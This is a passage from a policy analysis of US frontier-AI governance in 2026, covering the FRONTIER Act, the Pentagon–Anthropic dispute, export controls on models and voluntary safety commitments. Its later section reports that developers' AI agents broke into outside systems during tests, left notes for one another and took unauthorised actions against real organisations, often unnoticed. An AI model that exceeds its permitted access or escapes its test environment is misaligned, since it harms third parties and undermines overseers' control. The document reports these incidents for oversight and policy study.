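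Other developers agree with parts of this. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while Meta set up a political committee that year to oppose state regulation of AI. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and third-party audits. The power to stop a model is more contentious. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of the largest companies have said that governments could play a crucial role, but it is unclear how much oversight they would accept.

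### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. That timetable now looks out of reach. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had not published bill text by late November. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that handles the bill.

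Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. His bill has higher penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Days earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, so the bill would not have covered that incident. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

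Public opinion favours some kind of law. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trump has encouraged companies to regulate themselves. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. They also disagree among themselves. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no consensus on which core ideas to include in legislation or whether to pre-empt state law.

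A compromise might be easier on other subjects. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats could try to align their bills with the legislative framework the White House issued in March. That framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a law based on it could pass without addressing access to cyber models.

### Slow rules, China and misuse

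The government's record on speed is poor. Congress ordered a cyber incident-reporting rule in 2022, and companies are still waiting for it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with capacity to take clients. By comparison, OpenAI went from the general release of GPT-5.6 to Astra in eight weeks.

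The bill allows for some of this. Verifiers would choose the tests and could update their methods without a new regulation, and they would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. The emergency power has no waiting period. Congress would be giving the Commerce Department the kind of standing power that the TSA used on pipeline operators in 2021, and would be doing so before the next failure. The computing threshold is a worse problem, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the act will not cover those models until Congress amends it.

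Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation raises the objection about China, which he estimated in June was only three to six months behind the United States. If he is right, a rule that delayed American releases by three months could use up the entire lead. The FRONTIER Act would seldom cause such a delay, because it sets no waiting period and requires no approval before release. Developers would pay for auditors, verifiers and paperwork, but they would lose time only if the Secretary issued an order.

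A law that let officials choose the early users would carry a greater risk of delay. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to write its criteria before any model arrives, as the vaccine committee began its work months before doses were available. A law could also speed up access by setting deadlines. CISA waited about two months for Mythos Preview under an arrangement that had no deadlines.

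Castro also warned the June panel that a future administration could turn the process in Trump's executive order into a system of approval, even though the order rejects that idea, Broadband Breakfast reports. The danger is real, but it is at least as strong an argument against the voluntary arrangement as against a statute. Critics already describe the current process as de facto licensing, and nothing in the order gives a developer a hearing.

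Obernolte and Trahan tried to limit the power they were creating. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes section 8 as the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The limit would also apply to the president, and a developer could sue an official who ignored it. But a president who wanted to punish a company could cite a different ground, such as foreign policy, and argue that the section did not apply.

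The bill also does little to insulate the decision from the White House. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will, and the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can overrule the Under Secretary's advice. Judges could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a standard that usually favours the government. Congress could make misuse harder by having the Senate confirm the Under Secretary, requiring the Under Secretary to agree to any order, and letting a court review a provisional order within days.

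## Can government compel a developer?

The Trump administration tried to override an AI developer without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining restrictions on military use of its models. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a security risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Officials relied on statutes that Congress wrote before anyone sold a product like Claude, Anthropic's main model, and much of the argument is about whether those statutes apply.

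### The demand for all lawful uses

Most of the public record on the contract dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 27 August. She drew on the two sides' emails, memos and sworn statements.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Pentagon users had looser terms than commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

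In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language.

In Hegseth's view, the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives," decide what the military does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave a more practical reason: a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. He said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer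 (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan around a vital tool if its maker reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of Americans' location records from a data broker, but until recently it lacked the analysts to read them all. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

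Anthropic's argument about weapons is an ordinary one for a supplier, like a tyre maker's refusal to guarantee its tyres above a certain speed. On surveillance, Anthropic objected to what the law allows, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that nobody had elected Amodei to fill gaps in the law. But a company that declines to sell something for a particular purpose is not making law, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, as Hegseth pointed out.

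Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic sought "veto power" over military operations overstates what the contract gave the company. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users typed and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on them. If an officer broke the terms and Anthropic found out, its remedy would have been a contractual complaint.

### What the designation does

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later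 Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

The formal supply-chain-risk designation, dated 3 March, did much less than the posts had threatened. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases, including as a subcontractor, without the usual steps for blacklisting a contractor. A firm that writes radar software for the Air Force may not build Claude into that software, but its marketing department can still use Claude to draft a brochure. The designation does not fine Anthropic, stop it from releasing a model or require it to supply one. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider ban on commercial activity.

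More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying, in response to the posts as well as the law. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Hegseth used two statutes at once, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
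|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it describes | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
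| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to leave.

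The government's evidence was poor. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. In mid-March Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and warned of tampered updates instead. By then Anthropic had produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

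Pentagon officials had also skipped required steps. The statute required them to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why these would not be enough, but their notices contained no such explanation. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

Anthropic won nearly all of its case but lost its claim that Trump had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using Claude. Lin also left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military on its own terms.

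The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

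Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the Pentagon needed done. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they pointed to one agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a claim by Anthropic that a potential operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, like section 3252, required malicious intent.

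The two rulings are compatible, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. The majority has a reasonable case on the wording of the 2018 act, which refers to any person rather than an adversary. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is also, in a loose sense, manipulating how the product functions.

The majority is less convincing on the facts. The refusals that the government cited in Lin's court took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also had undisputed evidence that Amodei had told the Pentagon his company had no objection to the operation in question. Katsas and Rao are right that a model can refuse in a situation no tester thought of, without anyone at Anthropic doing anything.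 But this is true of every developer's models, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If all of them carry the risk, only the dispute over terms explains why Hegseth designated Anthropic and not the other suppliers.

This matters for cybersecurity because nearly all terms of access involve refusals. OpenAI's ordinary models, for example, would refuse some exploit requests even from an officer with lawful orders. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the 2018 act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A cyber-model developer that wants Pentagon business would have good reason to remove such restrictions before anyone asked.

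On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given the ruling as National Law Review describes it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

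### How the NSA could use Mythos anyway

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet news reports in April, weeks after the designation, said the agency was deploying Mythos Preview. Government lawyers gave Lin no evidence explaining why officials would work on such projects with a company they considered an intolerable risk. At least three legal explanations are possible.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the beginning of September, to phase out Anthropic's products. But a phase-out is meant for software already in use, and Mythos Preview was new.

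Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March may have helped, because it suspended Trump's order and the section 3252 designation before Anthropic announced the model. It did not affect the section 4713 designation, which still applied to Pentagon purchases.

The best explanation may be that the NSA bought nothing. Section 4713 governs procurement, and Anthropic told the court it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". If the NSA got Mythos Preview free, its lawyers could say there was no procurement to prohibit. This is a guess, because officials have not disclosed the terms.

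Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that officials did not believe their own finding. A more charitable reading is that the NSA could sensibly distrust Claude to follow orders during a missile attack and still want it to examine code. A refusal during an attack could lead to deaths, while a refusal to examine a piece of code would take up an analyst's afternoon. But the designation covered all of Anthropic's products and services, and officials who saw this difference could have written a narrower one.

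### The June directive

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent it a letter imposing export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter cited national security authorities but did not detail the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. National Law Review called the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

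CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's only explanation for cutting off Americans too was that it did so "to ensure compliance". Separating foreign users from Americans would have been difficult. Anthropic said Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, and an email address and a payment card do not show anyone's citizenship. Many users never log in to Anthropic at all. For example, a Canadian contractor in an American bank's Ohio office might send requests to Fable 5 without knowing it, because the bank has built the model into its customer-service software. National Law Review warned companies that such indirect use could count as an export. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, which gives a company a strong reason to shut a service down while it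 works out which users are foreign.

Anthropic had more choice with Mythos 5, because it had released that model to a limited number of vetted organisations and could have asked each to restrict it to American staff. This would have taken time and excluded some of the engineers who knew the software best, but it seems feasible. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. A company has many more allies in Washington when all its American customers have lost a product than when only foreigners have.

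Anthropic complied but objected the same day. It said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a general way round them. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a product over such flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

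This is the company's own description of the evidence against it, and it had a strong incentive to make that evidence sound trivial. The government's account is less detailed. Its best argument would be that stopping a harmless model does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running. Customers might lose two weeks' use of a harmless model, but if officials leave a dangerous one running while they check the evidence, attackers may break into systems that nobody can quickly secure again. That justifies a short pause while experts examine the report, but it does not explain why the letter lacked the details Anthropic would have needed to fix the problem.

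Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. In a letter that Reddie quotes, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the public had to wait. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both models.

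The directive affected some users it was not meant to stop. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5, so a national security measure took a tool away from people who defend national security systems. The European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly learned that it would not get access. Partners in Project Glasswing kept the older Mythos Preview, because the directive covered only the two new models. The interruption was probably bearable for them, but a utility that had rebuilt its repair process around Mythos 5 would have had to change it back overnight.

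### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law was designed for things that cross borders. If Anthropic emailed a model's weights to a laboratory in Toronto, it would plainly be exporting software. But an engineer in Toronto who uses Mythos 5 never receives the weights, which stay on a server in, say, Virginia. Only her questions and the model's answers cross the border. Reddie describes this as "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

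The law also covers "deemed exports." If an American firm shows controlled technical information to a foreign employee in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. The June directive depended on this rule, since it covered foreigners inside the United States. The Commerce Department's regulations apply the rule to technology and source code, but not to finished software in the form that a computer runs. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the source code nor the weights.

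The government could respond that the model's output is itself technology. If Mythos 5 explains to a foreign user how to exploit a flaw in a power-grid controller, the user may learn as much as an American engineer could teach him. This argument is serious, but it applies better to particular answers than to whole models. Fable 5 also plans holidays and corrects essays. Export law does not usually treat a teacher as controlled technology just because some of what she knows is controlled.

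Earlier practice also counts against the government. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that providing computing capacity to foreign customers over the internet was not in itself an export. In 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill doesn't prove that the department lacked this power, since Congress sometimes clarifies existing powers, but its sponsors evidently thought the law had a gap. The rules that come closest to covering models apply to their weights. According to Reddie, the department has a licensing category for weights that it does not currently enforce, and open models have so far not been subject to it.

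The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, however, gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for comments, as they did with some of Nvidia's chips. Lutnick's wording in June suggests that he used this method. The act also exempts most export decisions from the general statute under which companies sue agencies, which Anthropic relied on for several of its victories in the Pentagon case. A challenger would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

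Anthropic negotiated, and the dispute ended within three weeks, so no judge had to decide whether remote use of a model is an export. On balance, that theory looks doubtful as a basis for a general ban on a hosted model. But a lawsuit would take months, and officials can still use a legally weak power effectively if the developer can't keep its product offline that long.

### The Defense Production Act

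The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is the one existing law designed to make companies supply things. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew its main powers periodically. The president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can allocate goods and services in short supply. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so it covers much more than weapons. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used a different part of the act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

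Lin saw the two threats as contradictory, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. A negotiator can make incompatible threats in the hope of carrying out neither, but once Hegseth made the designation, his threat to use the Act became evidence against him.

The act would probably have worked better for moving the government's orders ahead of others than for changing the terms of sale. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or asks for something the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic would have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms because every version of its Pentagon policy had contained them. The government could have replied that the exception for regular terms is about prices and payment, and that deleting two sentences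 from a contract doesn't change the product.

That reply fails when the restriction is in the model itself, because Anthropic's engineers would have to build a different model to remove a refusal they had trained into Claude. The FBI faced a similar problem in 2016, when it obtained a court order telling Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how far the government can force a company's engineers to do such work.

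Compelling access to an existing model would be easier. In April the government could have tried to use the act to get CISA priority access to Mythos Preview, on the same terms as Anthropic's other partners. Anthropic would have had few grounds for refusing, because it was already supplying the product. Officials might even have tried to get access for a maker of water-pump controllers, although using the act to direct a service to a private company would be bolder. There is no sign that anyone considered using the act this way, and if the White House was holding CISA back, the act would have made no difference.

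### Stopping a model and directing it

The three laws give officials quite different kinds of control.

| Law | Can officials stop a release? | Can they make a developer serve someone it has turned down? | Can they change the terms of access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk statutes | No | No | No, but they can stop buying |
| Export controls | Yes, if remote use counts as an export | No | Yes, by putting conditions on a licence |
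| Defense Production Act | No | Possibly, if the developer already sells the product | Doubtful |

In June the Commerce Department came closer to choosing users than the table shows. Lutnick banned a whole class of users and then exempted organisations on a list, so he decided who could have Mythos 5 for the last days of the month. But he could only permit access, so Anthropic could still have declined to serve the maker of the water-pump controllers even if it had been on his list.

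The power to stop a release also helps officials bargain over terms, because a developer with a product offline will accept conditions it would have rejected before. This works best when officials want tighter access. If they want a developer to admit more hospitals or switch off a safeguard for the NSA, threatening to block the model works less well, because carrying out the threat would take the model away from the defenders they are trying to help. They could instead threaten to block a profitable commercial release unless the developer gives hospitals free access. Export law offers no obvious basis for that demand, since American hospitals' access has little to do with what foreigners may use.

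In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the business. The Pentagon found a replacement on the market within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the military. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Such competition can give the government better terms than any of the three laws, but only if a rival sells something comparable, and in April 2026 no rival had an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

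## Do voluntary commitments hold?

Officials can stop an AI model more easily than they can make its developer cooperate. They rely mostly on voluntary commitments to get early access, audits and prompt news of accidents. These commitments are public or signed promises that no law requires and no regulator can enforce as such. Developers have kept some of them and dropped at least one important one. Outsiders often can't tell which promises a company is keeping, because few promises require the company to show evidence.

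### What can give a promise force

A promise is most binding when it is in a contract. A hospital group with a one-year supply contract, for example, can sue the developer for cutting it off early. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a pledge on a company's website usually has no other party.

Consumer-protection law covers some promises that contract law doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it often has to obtain an order first and then seek a fine if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order not to do so again. In 2019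 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The ban works better against false statements than against abandoned plans. If a developer tells customers that it isolates its models during tests when it doesn't, the FTC has a case. If the developer sincerely promises to start isolating them next year and then announces that it won't, the FTC probably has no case. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a company to promise less or describe its promises as aims.

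Government can also make a voluntary commitment a condition of purchase, for instance by barring federal agencies from buying from a developer that hasn't had an outside audit. The Pentagon used its purchasing power for the opposite purpose in its dispute with Anthropic, pressing the company to drop restrictions it had set itself.

Other promises depend on reputation, which works only when outsiders can see a breach, and on the fear of regulation, which the promises themselves can weaken. In 2023, when the first companies made AI commitments to the White House, lawyers at Morrison Foerster wrote in Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit To White House Supported Guidelines* that the promises might forestall regulation, since Congress would be in less of a hurry if companies were already behaving well. If that happens, companies lose one of their main reasons for keeping their promises.

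### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed up to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues.

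No contract or purchasing rule supported these promises. The FTC could have acted against a signatory that falsely claimed to have kept a promise, but otherwise companies' only reasons to comply were their reputations and the prospect of a law. President Biden's later executive order on AI has been revoked, but nobody cancelled the commitments, and OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* still mentions them among the building blocks of a national safety system.

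*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the signatories. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, relying only on what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

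The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

Two of the detailed results bear directly on cybersecurity. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, based on their testing agreements with the institute that became CAISI. And 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which foreign spy agencies would want to steal. The paper gives the average score on weights as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be the right one, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three tests, so the average cannot be higher than about 21 per cent.

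A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences. The scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them.

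The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A developer that would have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway scores the same as one that started because of its promise to the White House. The study does establish that the White House collected these promises without arranging for anyone to check them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future commitments should report publicly after six months on what they have done about each one.

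### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had meanwhile made a more demanding promise than any of the eight. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with the models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

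Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. No contract or purchasing rule prevented the change. The FTC would also have had trouble calling the change deceptive, because Anthropic announced it.

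Developers keep some promises that cost them money. In the same week, Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use at the risk of its Pentagon contract, and gave up the promise that could have threatened its place among the leading developers. The two decisions suggest that a company will accept a large loss to keep a commitment, but probably won't keep one that threatens its competitive position.

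A company can also delay a model without having pledged to do so. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns. Nobody outside the company could have required the delay or known that one was needed.

### When developers' own models broke into other systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to decide how soon to admit that their models had got into other people's systems. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. Nolan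 reports that at a conference that month, two OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents in a test had started leaving notes for one another.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Brinsa (2026) in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Anthropic found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, in incidents going back to April. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

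Other disclosures followed. Meta reported in early August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company's systems during a test and made unauthorised changes. According to Keith, OpenAI said in late September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau but had not reached private information. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes another of OpenAI's cases, involving Medicare in Australia, only as a hack that targeted an Australian government website.

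In the table, a dash means that the source given for the case has no date for that step.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with early signs in May | 20 July | By 16 July, before OpenAI knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, later in July from OpenAI | OpenAI's August report; Nolan |
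| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Late July | Late July at the earliest, for the two it reached | 30 July | Brinsa; Anadolu Agency |
| Meta and an outside company | – | – | – | By 6 August | Nolan |
| Google and three companies | – | – | – | September | Cilluffo and Sellers |
| OpenAI and US government websites | Summer | – | – | Late September | Keith; Associated Press |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare case | – | – | – | By 30 September | Eastland |

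Where the dates are known, the developers published soon after they understood what had happened. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first incident, then announced it within days. The delay came from poor monitoring, so a rule requiring companies to disclose incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have made little difference, and a rule requiring someone to monitor the tests would have helped more.

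Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for voluntary reporting. Two of the affected organisations did not know anyone had been in their systems, and no American law clearly required the company to publish. California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably did not cover these break-ins.

However, Anthropic looked for the incidents only after OpenAI had announced its own, and OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had gone public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, or kept quiet to protect its reputation, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what its agents had done, and Anthropic might not have searched its records at all.

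The companies also selected which cases are publicly known. Researchers at the AI companies say that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Axios reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (cited in Common Dreams, 2026, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*). Many of these may be trivial, such as a model opening a public web page it had no need to see, but for now the companies' own employees decide which ones are.

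A government tester had the same problem in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that the institute made this public by 6 August and disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Public control of a test therefore doesn't prevent an accident, though the institute was at least prompt and specific about its own part.

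### The White House Accord

The incidents made a federal law more likely, at least for a while. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports that senators from both parties were discussing a bill in mid-September. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. The story adds that the bill was unlikely to pass because President Trump considered existing powers sufficient.

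Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two companies that sell other developers' models through their clouds.

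The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
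2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
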